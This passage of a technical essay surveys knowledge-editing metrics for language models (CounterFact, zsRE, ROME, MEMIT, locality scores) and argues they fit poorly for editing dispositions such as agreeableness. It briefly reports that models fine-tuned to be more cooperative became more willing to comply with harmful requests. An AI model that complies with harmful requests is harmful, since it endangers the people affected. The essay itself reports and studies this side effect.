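# Why fact-editing locality metrics do not carry over to edits of language model dispositions

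## Editing a fact and editing a disposition

A large language model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date, such as when a president leaves office or a footballer changes clubs. Retraining the whole model to fix one of them is far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have worked on model editing, or knowledge editing. This means changing what a trained model outputs on one matter while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Researchers now have many methods and a fairly standard set of tests.

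More recently, some of the same researchers have tried to edit things other than facts, such as a model's personality, opinions or moral leanings, and have kept the tests they used for facts. One of these tests, locality, checks that everything outside the edit stayed the same. It works best when most things lie outside the edit, as they do when the edit changes the location of a building. It is much less clear that most things lie outside an edit to a trait like agreeableness, which should affect much of what a model writes.

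### What a fact edit changes

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of", and the object is Seattle. A fact edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o∗). If o∗ is Paris, the edited model should place the Space Needle in Paris.

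Researchers often choose false facts like this one because an unedited model gives "Paris" a low score. If the model answers "Paris" after the edit, the edit probably caused it. Earlier benchmarks often used changes that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it is.

To query a model about a triple, someone has to turn the triple into a prompt, and many prompts can serve for the same triple ("Where is the Space Needle?", "The Space Needle is in downtown ..."). *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) groups all the prompts about a given subject and relation into one set. The discussion below relies heavily on that set.

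Researchers judge an edit on three measures. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the intended output on the edited prompt. Generalization is how far the edit holds on other prompts where it should, which in practice are mostly rewordings. Locality is how far the model's behaviour stays unchanged on prompts the edit should not affect. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that efficacy is also called reliability, generalization is called generality or paraphrase, and locality is called specificity.

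*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines efficacy, generalization and locality as averages over prompts. If f is the original model and f∗ is the edited one, efficacy and generalization are each the share of prompts on which f∗ gives the new answer. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which f∗(x) = f(x), meaning that the model's answer has not changed. Unlike the other two, locality on this definition needs no target answer, only the original model for comparison.

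An edit can score very well on efficacy and generalization and still badly damage the model's other knowledge. Meng and colleagues used several editing methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After two of them, the model also placed Robert Millikan, a different physicist, in medicine. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on false facts from Meng and colleagues' collection. Efficacy was 99.9% and generalization 97.5%, but locality fell to 1.0%. This is why researchers who edit facts also test neighborhood prompts, which are questions about related subjects whose answers should stay the same.

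### Scope, and everything outside it

An edit's scope is the set of prompts on which it should change the output. Generalization concerns prompts inside the scope, and locality concerns prompts outside it. The term comes from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, who define scope as the inputs whose true label the edit affects. In their example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the prime minister of the UK. Rewordings of the question of who is prime minister are in scope, and so are "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the post. Similarly, an edit to the Space Needle's location should change the answer to a question about which country to fly to for a visit, but not the answer to a question about Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle.

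The scope of an edit is a bit unclear even for facts. Wang and colleagues count only prompts about the same subject and relation as in scope, and they treat the logical consequences of an edit separately, as portability. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they train a classifier on examples of prompts inside and outside it. Their editor, SERAC, stores each edit in a memory and leaves the original model unchanged. For each new prompt, the classifier estimates the probability that it falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the probability is at least one half, a second, smaller model answers in light of that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

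SERAC implements the general formulation of model editing rather literally. Wang and colleagues state model editing as a constrained optimization problem in which the edited model f∗ should come as close as possible to the target answers for prompts in scope, subject to f∗(x) = f(x) for every prompt x out of scope, where f is the original model. Researchers can test only a sample of the out-of-scope prompts, but the constraint covers all of them, so ideally nobody could tell the edited model from the original except by asking about the edited matter.

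Wang and colleagues also explain why locality is a sensible goal. The knowledge that needs updating is usually a tiny fraction of what the model holds, so most prompts should get the same output as before. This reasoning assumes that edits are small, which is a safe assumption for a fact about the Space Needle because hardly any prompts concern it.

### What a disposition is

A disposition is a trait, value or preference that shows as a tendency across many different outputs of a model. One reply can be enough to tell where a model places the Space Needle, but not whether the model is kind.

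In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use a definition from psychology, in which behavioural dispositions are the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. Traits such as empathy or impulsiveness are the dimensions along which people describe these tendencies. To measure a trait, they describe a situation in which a user wants advice and can take one of two actions, one of which expresses the trait. They sample 20 answers from the model and calculate the share that recommend that action. They repeat this for more than 2,000 situations. The result is a set of rates, which, unlike a fact, has no object o.

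*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation. Each trait has at least 100 test questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

Researchers disagree about how far such numbers reflect real dispositions. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five persona prompts, such as utilitarian and taoist, and found that the persona explained 79% of the variance in its scores and the model 21%. The paper treats the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions which persist across prompts, but the 79% could equally be evidence that prompts easily change how models behave. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical.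 One artifact familiar from human testing is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with questionnaire items whatever their content. Taubenfeld and colleagues have a different reason to distrust questionnaires, which is that models often describe themselves as low in impulsiveness and then recommend the impulsive option.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also raises a philosophical worry, in Aristotelian terms, that a sample of outputs does not identify a unique disposition behind them. That seems right, but an editor can make a lot of progress without knowing which disposition is there. Someone who wants more agreeable replies can count agreeable replies, whatever inner state produces them. The definition above requires only this kind of counting, done over many prompts and with actual behaviour preferred to self-description.

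### A tower, a band and a temperament

An edit that makes a language model say the Space Needle is in Paris has one right answer and a small scope, so anyone can check it with a handful of questions.

Now suppose the edit should give the model a gloomy view of the band Coldplay, an example from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*. Asked its opinion of Coldplay, an unedited model may be enthusiastic in one reply and indifferent in the next. After an edit towards neuroticism, it might answer that all the hype leaves it a little overwhelmed. There is no longer a single correct sentence, since the model can express gloom about Coldplay in many ways. But the edit's scope is still easy to define, because it should affect answers about Coldplay and no other topic. Topic-tied trait edits can therefore be given a locality score. Mitchell and colleagues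 had done something similar a year earlier with a chatbot's sentiment about bananas.

An edit can affect more than it was meant to, even when its intended scope is easy to define. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether opinion edits leave other public figures and other issues unchanged, and methods that rely on fine-tuning do badly on both. The test can catch this failure because an evaluator can specify beforehand which figure and issue the edit concerns.

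An edit to agreeableness has no clear boundary between the prompts it should affect and those it shouldn't. Agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, covers roughly warmth and readiness to cooperate. A more agreeable model should sound different when it reviews an essay, turns down a request, argues about tax policy or tells a user that their code has a bug. It may well sound different when it talks about Coldplay, too. The edit also lacks the subject, relation and object of a fact triple, so there is no object to swap.

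### How researchers edit dispositions

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for editing facts into five families. Four techniques matter most for editing dispositions, and they overlap only partly with those five families.

Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that hold an association and rewrite them. The best-known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues, which treats a weight matrix W in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k∗ is the model's internal representation of the fact's subject, and the value v∗ is a vector that makes the model produce the new object. ROME solves for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk∗ = v∗ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. A trait has no subject to supply the key. To apply ROME to moral behaviour, *Model Editing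 as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a whole moral scenario as the subject and the model's action as the object.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Hunter and colleagues use either 50 example answers per trait or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and each answer's trait score is its reward.

A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, but not its weights. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) run a model on 1,000 pairs of texts, one high and one low in a trait, and average the difference in activations. While the model is answering, they add a multiple of that average to raise the trait or subtract it to lower the trait. They do this at only about 0.5% of the neurons.

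In-context editing puts the change into the prompt. For a fact, this can be a sentence saying that the Space Needle is in Paris. For a disposition, it is usually a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) or a few sample replies. Hunter and colleagues use eight sample replies. The effect depends on that text being in the prompt.

ROME's key belongs to one subject, which defines where the edit should apply. The other three methods don't define this when someone uses them for a general trait. An active steering vector or system prompt affects responses to questions about tax as well as questions about towers, which is the intended effect when editing a general trait.

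### What "nothing else changed" could mean

The borrowed test fits dispositions awkwardly, as Huang and colleagues' paper shows. They keep both the triple and the constraint that f∗(x) = f(x) for all prompts outside the edited scenarios. Later in the paper, they report that an edit can shift a model's moral behaviour across many other scenarios, and they present this as one of the technique's capabilities. Such a shift counts as damage under the constraint, even though it is the purpose of the edit for somebody who wants a more ethical model.

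Edits to dispositions still need a locality test, because they do have unintended side effects. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to be more cooperative, all three also became more willing to comply with harmful requests. A useful score would catch this, but it would have to separate such side effects from the changes that are part of being cooperative, and a more cooperative model should answer many prompts differently. For the Space Needle, the triple specifies the intended change before anyone runs a test. A trait has no triple, so it is unclear what "nothing else changed" means when the intended change should show almost everywhere.

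## How a locality score for facts is computed

Most published locality figures for fact edits come from two collections of test edits, CounterFact and zsRE. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in 2022 to test ROME. Each of the 21,919 records in CounterFact contains a false fact to write into a model and prompts for checking what the edit did.

### From a false fact to ten neighborhood prompts

Every record starts from a fact (s, r, oᶜ), where s is the subject, r is the relation and oᶜ is the correct object. In one record, the fact is that Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues took these facts from ParaRel, a collection with hand-written prompt templates for each relation. They then drew a false object o∗ from the objects of other ParaRel facts with the same relation, so that the replacement is the right kind of thing, in this case another city, Glasgow. Two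 rewordings of the prompt test whether the edit generalizes.

The locality test uses other subjects that have the same relation to the same object, found by querying Wikidata, a public database of facts. For Gazi University, these are other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, the airline AnadoluJet and the football club Gençlerbirliği. Each record has ten neighborhood prompts about subjects like these. The edit concerns only Gazi University, so the edited model should still place the others in Ankara.

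Meng and colleagues chose facts about neighboring subjects rather than random facts because a model represents similar subjects in similar ways internally, so an edit that spills over is most likely to affect facts about those neighbors.

To score an edit, an evaluator runs the edited model on each neighborhood prompt and reads off two probabilities. P∗(oᶜ) is the probability of the old, correct object, and P∗(o∗) is the probability of the new, false one. The prompt is a success if the old object is still ahead. The Neighborhood Score (NS) is the success rate, and the Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) is the average lead:

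NS = share of neighborhood prompts with P∗(oᶜ) > P∗(o∗)

NM = average of P∗(oᶜ) − P∗(o∗)

The table below shows the calculation for five of the ten prompts for Gazi University. The subjects come from the real record, but the probabilities are invented.

| Subject of the prompt | P∗(Ankara) | P∗(Glasgow) | Difference | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT Haber | 0.30 | 0.02 | +0.28 | yes |
| AnadoluJet | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.07 | yes |
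| Turkish Red Crescent | 0.25 | 0.01 | +0.24 | yes |
| Turkish Historical Society | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.13 | no |
| Gençlerbirliği | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.01 | yes |

Four of the five prompts succeed, so NS is 80%. The differences add up to 0.47, so NM is 0.47 / 5 = 0.094.

In the last row, Ankara and Glasgow together get 7% of the probability, which leaves 93% for everything else. The model might now give a 60% probability to the club being in Istanbul, and the prompt would still count as a success.

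Neither formula includes the unedited model, so an evaluator can't tell from NS alone how much of a shortfall the edit caused. Unedited models also make mistakes on these prompts. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 78.1% and GPT-J scores 83.0%, so it is sensible to compare NS with those scores rather than with 100%.

There is also a cheap way to get a good locality score, which is to leave the model alone. Meng and colleagues therefore combine locality with efficacy and generalization in a single Score, S, which is a harmonic mean:

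S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The Efficacy Score (ES) is the share of edited prompts on which the new object is now more probable than the old one. The Paraphrase Score (PS) is the same share for reworded prompts. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its three parts is low, so even a perfect ES can't make up for heavy damage to neighboring facts.

### The zsRE version, and drawdown

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with one fact to edit in, one rewording and one unrelated fact. The edits in zsRE are true. One sample record sets the year in which the army commissioned the Panzer 58, a tank, to 1958. The unrelated question that goes with it is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended.

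Locality on zsRE is the edited model's accuracy on these unrelated questions. If oᶜ is the recorded answer, the model gets the point only when oᶜ is its most probable answer of all:

locality = share of unrelated questions with oᶜ = argmaxₒ P∗(o)

This is stricter than CounterFact's comparison, where the old answer has to score higher than only one alternative. But an edit is much less likely to change the answers to these questions, which Mitchell and colleagues drew at random from other entries in the dataset. They added the questions in their work on MEND, an editor that trains a separate network to predict weight changes. With questions drawn this way, the edit might be about a tank and the question about a strike, and there is no particular reason to expect one to affect the other.

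On zsRE, unedited GPT-2 XL answers 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. After editing with each of the seven editors that Meng and colleagues tried, accuracy ranged from 23.2% to 24.9%. Plain fine-tuning scored lowest, but it lost only one percentage point, so it looks almost harmless by this measure. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the same model cut the Neighborhood Score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that zsRE's locality score is not a sensitive measure of damage, and the CounterFact result supports this.

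Work on MEND and on SERAC, the memory-based editor, usually reports the damage itself, under the name drawdown. Drawdown is the loss of performance on out-of-scope prompts after an edit, so lower is better. For zsRE, Meng and colleagues measure it on the unrelated facts that the original model used to get right, and count how many the edited model gets wrong. As a share, this is:

drawdown = (facts right before and wrong after) / (facts right before)

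Drawdown can differ from the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 24 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and after an edit it gets 4 of those 24 wrong but happens to get 4 others right (the numbers are again invented). Its accuracy is still 24%, so accuracy shows no damage, but drawdown is 4/24, or about 17%. A limit of drawdown is that it excludes the 76 questions the model got wrong before the edit, where it had no knowledge to lose. Someone also has to know the right answers to identify the 24 questions that count.

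### Why this test suits ROME

CounterFact swaps the subject and keeps the relation. This is a natural test for ROME, because the subject determines where a ROME edit applies.

Meng and colleagues give a closed form for Ŵ, the matrix that replaces the original weights W so that the edited subject's key k∗ returns the value v∗:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

C is a matrix, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, that records how keys vary together. The second term of Ŵ is a rank-one matrix, so it can add only multiples of a single vector, Λ. The multiple depends on how much the incoming key overlaps with k∗.

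To see what happens to a different subject, multiply Ŵ by that subject's key k and rearrange:

Ŵk = Wk + α(k) · (v∗ − Wk∗), where α(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

α(k) is the fraction of the edit that reaches the subject with key k. It is 1 for the edited subject, where the layer returns exactly v∗, and 0 for a key with no overlap, where the output doesn't change. Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and α for the Champs-Élysées is 0.1. The layer's output for the Champs-Élysées then shifts by a tenth of the full change, which is probably too little to stop the model from placing it in Paris.

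This makes CounterFact a fair test of ROME, and in one respect a demanding one, since neighbors are the subjects whose keys should overlap most with k∗. But Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging over several short random texts that end in the subject's name, so it depends only on the subject, not on headquarters or any other relation. A prompt about a different property of the same subject therefore produces nearly the same key, α is close to 1, and the prompt receives nearly the whole edit.

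ROME gives other facts about the edited subject some protection. It chooses v∗ to make the new object likely, but penalizes values that change how the model continues a prompt of the form "Gazi University is a". This penalty helps the model keep treating Gazi University as a university. It does much less to preserve the university's founding date or number of students, and CounterFact's neighborhood prompts include no questions about such facts.

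### Fine-tuning on GPT-J

The result that did most to make the case for neighborhood prompts is a comparison on GPT-J over 2,000 records. Meng and colleagues report these figures, in percent, with NM in percentage points:

| Editor | Efficacy (ES) | Generalization (PS) | Locality (NS) | NM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 | 25.5 |
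| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −6.0 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 | 91.5 |

Every edit succeeded with plain fine-tuning, but the model then preferred the false object on nearly 90% of neighborhood prompts, up from 17% before the edit. Training had raised the probability of the new answer, and nothing in the training objective tied that answer to one subject. In effect, the model learned to place Ankara's other organisations in Glasgow too. Constrained fine-tuning, which keeps every weight close to its original value, preserved the answers on neighborhood prompts, but the edit failed on about half of the reworded prompts. ROME was the only editor in the comparison that did well on both neighborhood and reworded prompts.

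The harmonic mean of fine-tuning's three scores is 25.5%, barely better than the score for the unedited model. An ordinary average would be 69%, which looks respectable.

Yao and colleagues found an even lower score, 1.0%, for fine-tuning on GPT-J. This may be partly because they count only an unchanged answer as a success, while CounterFact requires only that the model give the old object a higher probability than the new one.

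Nobody now proposes unconstrained fine-tuning on a single sentence as a serious way to edit facts, but the comparison established neighbors as the place to look for damage. Some editing methods now include neighboring knowledge in the editing step. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports up to 6 percentage points less disruption of neighbors, though damage can also occur elsewhere.

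### Mentioning the edited subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found side effects of edits by including the edited subject in the prompt. They used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When "Louvre" appeared earlier in the text, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave higher scores to words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers call such edits loud facts.

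CounterFact can't detect either effect, because its neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject and its score is based on only two possible answers. So Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made a variant, CounterFact+, that puts the edit statement before every neighborhood prompt. Suppose the edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A CounterFact neighborhood prompt would be "The native language of Montesquieu is", since Montesquieu was also a French speaker. The CounterFact+ version is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

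They tested three editors on GPT-J, including MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. The Neighborhood Scores were:

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat text from the prompt. The edit can't have caused that loss, so the gap between each editor and the unedited model is a better guide than the raw drop. ROME is 4 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. MEMIT's gap grows from 1 point to 23, while constrained fine-tuning's grows only from 4 to 9, which moves constrained fine-tuning from joint last to first. ROME's gap is larger on GPT-2 XL, where it scores 14% and the unedited model scores 52%.

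Constrained fine-tuning still generalizes poorly, so it is not the better editor overall. But a near-perfect locality score can depend on test prompts that leave out one name. In real use, that name will often be present, because people who ask a model about the Louvre tend to ask their next question in the same conversation.

For changes like the one to "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues propose a second measure, the Neighborhood KL Divergence. It compares the next-word probabilities of the original model, P, and the edited model, P∗, over the whole vocabulary:

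NKL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P∗(w) ), summed over every word w

Neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL) is zero if the model's output distributions before and after an edit are identical, and it grows as they move apart. It can be computed without knowing the right answer, which makes it an early example of behavioural deviation, the distance between those two distributions. On GPT-J, moving from CounterFact to CounterFact+ raised NKL about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only by a factor of about 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. These ratios are more informative than the values themselves, which are around 0.00001, because it is unclear how large a value would have to be before a user noticed anything.

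CounterFact+ is also limited, as its creators acknowledge, because they found the problem by inspecting failures by hand. That method doesn't scale, and somebody will have to find the next blind spot by chance too.

### Keeping the subject and changing the relation

The algebra of ROME's update suggests also checking other facts about the edited subject. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) test this in *Precise Localization of Memories*. In their example, an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles. Models edited with earlier methods then also give Los Angeles as the previous host city.

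Pan and colleagues use three datasets from the KnowEdit benchmark, where at most 0.9% of the locality prompts change the subject. Nearly all the others keep the subject and change the relation, so the design is almost the reverse of CounterFact's. Like Yao and colleagues, they score locality by whether the model's top answer is the same as before the edit, even if that answer is wrong.

On GPT-J, 99.2% of ROME's edits succeeded, but the edited model kept its old answer on only 37.4% of prompts about other properties of the same subject. The figure was 53.2% for MEMIT and 84.2% for FiNE, Pan and colleagues' own editor, which changes weights only at a small set of neurons that contribute most to the old answer. FiNE's edits succeeded 99.8% of the time. The pattern is similar on LLaMA-3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, where the conference submission of *Precise Localization of Memories*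 lists 41.9% for ROME, 39.5% for MEMIT and 90.5% for FiNE.

In one of its examples, an edit is meant to change only the occupation of Jean Smart, an American actress, from voice actor to cello teacher. After the edit with ROME, the model also gives her a birthplace in the Czech Republic. With MEMIT, she comes from Hungary, and with FiNE, she is still from Seattle. The false origins may reflect an association between cello teaching and central Europe.

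ROME's 37.4% here is not directly comparable to its 78.9% on CounterFact, because keeping the same top answer is harder than keeping one answer ahead of another. Strict scoring can't fully explain the low score, though, since FiNE was scored the same way and kept more than twice as many answers. Pan and colleagues were promoting their own editor, which is a reason for some scepticism about such comparisons, but they took the test from an existing benchmark, and one would predict this result from a key that encodes only the subject.

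Their results also show that an editor can score well on locality by failing to make the edit. An older editor called Knowledge Neurons kept 80.2% of answers on GPT-J, close to FiNE's figure. But it produced the new answer only 18.1% of the time, slightly less often than the unedited model did. Pan and colleagues mark its locality as invalid, because a model that an editor has failed to change will behave as it did before.

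### Testing without a list of prompts

CounterFact+ and the relation test each fill a gap by adding another kind of prompt. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to relying on lists of written prompts in general, since any such list covers only a small part of what a model knows. Their alternative, embedding-virtualized knowledge, produces test inputs by adding noise.

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, its embedding. Liu and colleagues take the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt and add random Gaussian noise, either to the tokens of the subject, to those of the relation or to all of them. The result lies near the original prompt in the model's input space but usually matches no sentence that anyone could type. They feed the same noisy input to the original and the edited model and compare the hidden states at the final token, h_pre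 and h_post:

Embedding Stability = cos(h_pre, h_post)

A value of 1, which Liu and colleagues report as 100, means the two states point in the same direction. This measure can be used on noisy prompts, which have no correct answer. They made 6,000 such prompts from 2,000 CounterFact prompts. They also compute a Text Stability score by making the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary prompts that relate to the edited fact but have no single right completion.

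Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each model, while Meng and colleagues made one edit at a time, so the results of the two papers aren't comparable. With AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME and MEMIT, GPT-2 XL reached an efficacy of 99.6%, but its Embedding Stability was only 67.7 and its Text Stability 75.6. Liu and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that conventional benchmarks overestimate how robust editing methods are.

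That conclusion seems too quick. Efficacy is a percentage of successes and stability is a cosine, so there is no reason to expect similar numbers. CounterFact also already showed some harm to this edited model, whose locality had fallen from 78.7% to 70.1%. And the new measure ranks editors in mostly the same order as the old one. On GPT-J, the order of the six editors is identical on CounterFact locality, Embedding Stability and Text Stability, and it is almost the same on the other two models. CounterFact+, by contrast, changed which editor came first.

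Liu and colleagues also have no way to say how much noise puts an input outside the edit's scope. A changed output is a success if the noise is so small that the input is practically the edited prompt, but it is damage if the noise is large enough to put the input out of scope. They also built a version of AlphaEdit that penalizes changes on noisy inputs. On LLaMA-3, raising the weight of that penalty tenfold improved CounterFact locality from 78.3% to 80.5% but lowered generalization from 90.4% to 89.4% and efficacy from 99.3% to 98.1%. These differences are small, but their direction is what one would expect if the penalty prevents changes on some inputs that the edit was supposed to change.

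### What a locality score takes for granted

Someone who computes a Neighborhood Score for an edit relies on five assumptions. All of them are reasonable for the headquarters of Gazi University.

- The edit has an addressable subject. The evaluator finds neighbors by replacing the subject, and ROME uses the subject's key to decide where the edit applies. The relation test and CounterFact+ need a subject as well, one to hold it fixed and the other to mention it.

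- The scope is small. Nobody checks whether each neighborhood prompt is really out of scope, because an edit about one university should leave an airline alone. Facts do have ripple effects on other facts, but these are rare enough that a prompt about another subject is nearly always a safe choice.

- Two fixed strings stand for the old and the new answer. Without "Ankara" and "Glasgow", there would be no pair of probabilities to compare. Evaluators can turn such strings into a score in several ways, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examines three of them, but each requires a definite answer to look for.

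- Someone knows the prior answer. For CounterFact, it comes from Wikidata. *MuEdit* (2026) still scores locality in this way, as accuracy against the recorded old object. Pan and colleagues avoid the need for a database by using the original model's own top answer, and a comparison of whole distributions or hidden states does without a single answer altogether.

- "Unchanged" is the ideal. This assumption has outlasted the others. It holds for the noisy inputs of Liu and colleagues as much as for the random questions in zsRE. In *KLOD* (2026), locality is the share of tokens on which the edited model's predictions match those of the original, so an editor gets full marks only if no prediction on the test prompts has changed.

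## Scores that need a fixed answer

Scoring locality against a fixed answer causes trouble even for facts. It causes much more for a trait like warmth.

Wei Liu, Haomei Xu and colleagues examine the problem in fact editing in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They are a different group from the Liu team that tests edits with noisy embeddings.

### Checking against a recorded answer

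Wei Liu's team describes three locality scores, all of which rely on a recorded answer. One of their test questions is who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the recorded answer is "Hugo Weaving".

Exact match is the strictest of these scores. The edited model writes its own reply, which counts as a success only if it is the string "Hugo Weaving". Researchers seldom use exact match for locality, perhaps because every editor scores so badly on it.

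Teacher-forced token accuracy gives credit for parts of an answer. The evaluator feeds in the question and the recorded answer, and checks at each position whether the recorded token is the model's most probable next one. If the recorded answer starts with "Hugo" but the model would have started with "Mel", that token is marked wrong, and the evaluator still supplies "Hugo" and checks what the model predicts after it. The score is the share of tokens the model gets right. The 24.2% that Meng and colleagues report for unedited GPT-2 XL on zsRE is probably a teacher-forced score, since Wei Liu's team get 24.9% for that model with teacher forcing and 0% with exact match.

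The Neighborhood Score uses contrastive comparison, which only requires the old answer to be more probable than the new one. When answers have several tokens, the evaluator computes each token's probability with the earlier part of the answer fed in, then multiplies the probabilities.

Teacher forcing is known to overstate how well editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared it with free generation, in which a model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Efficacy fell for every editing method under free generation, and most for the weaker ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore treats free generation as a core test.

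### What the recorded answer misses

A recorded answer is a poor measure of how a model behaved before an edit if the model never gave that answer. Wei Liu's team sampled 2,000 locality questions from zsRE and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them before any edit. GPT-5 nano, a second language model, judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the recorded answers. An edit could not damage a correct answer on the remaining questions, because the model had not given one.

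Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the record. For example, "MIT" fails if the record has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Among the 33% of questions that the model answered correctly, exact match was only 0.5%. Llama probably replied to many of these questions in whole sentences, which would not match either. On a version of CounterFact, where prompts are unfinished sentences and a short completion is natural, exact match reached 35.7% among the replies that agreed with the record.

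Teacher forcing avoids some of this but adds its own bias. Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. With teacher forcing, Llama predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly on the zsRE questions it got wrong and 40.6% on those it got right. A three-point difference between not knowing an answer and knowing it is too small for the score to be much use in judging whether an edit destroyed knowledge.

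Contrastive comparison looks better here, scoring 97.6% on the CounterFact prompts that Llama answered correctly and 81.2% on the others. Wei Liu's team attributes such high scores on unknown facts to biases that don't depend on the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because relevant knowledge can also raise the score. A model that wrongly places an Ankara football club in Istanbul may still prefer Ankara to Glasgow because it knows that the club is Turkish.

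They also complain that these scores turn a continuous change into a yes or a no. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of Ankara from 0.60 to 0.31 and raises Glasgow's from 0.02 to 0.30. Contrastive comparison records a success both before and after the edit.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

The repair that Wei Liu's team propose is to drop the recorded answer and compare the two models directly. For a question q that the edit should not affect, they define the loss of locality as

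L(q) = d(f(q), f∗(q))

where d is some measure of how far apart the outputs of the original and edited models are. This is behavioural deviation.

One choice for d is the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions:

L_KL(q) = D_KL( f(q) ‖ f∗(q) )

This is the same measure as the NKL of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, and Wei Liu's team use it only as a baseline. Because its values are hard to interpret, they add a measure that runs from 0 to 100%, the top-k overlap:

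overlap_k(q) = |S_k(q) ∩ S∗_k(q)| / k

S_k(q) is the set of the k most probable next tokens under the original model, and S∗_k(q) is the corresponding set for the edited model.

For example, the original model's five most likely continuations for a neighborhood prompt might be Ankara, Istanbul, Turkey, Izmir and "the", in that order. After the edit, they might be Istanbul, Ankara, Glasgow, Turkey and "the". Four of the five tokens appear in both lists, so the top-5 overlap is 80%. The top-1 overlap is 0, because Istanbul has replaced Ankara in first place. Contrastive comparison would count this prompt as a success, because Ankara is still more likely than Glasgow.

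A larger k gives a finer scale for each prompt, but top-k overlap ignores order and probability within the set. If the original model gave Ankara a probability of 90% and the edited one gives it 25%, the top-5 overlap can still be 100%.

### How much the new scores detect

To find out whether these measures detect more than the old ones, Wei Liu's team made the same edits with different amounts of protection for other knowledge. They used MEMIT, which picks a change Δ to a weight matrix W by minimizing

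Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

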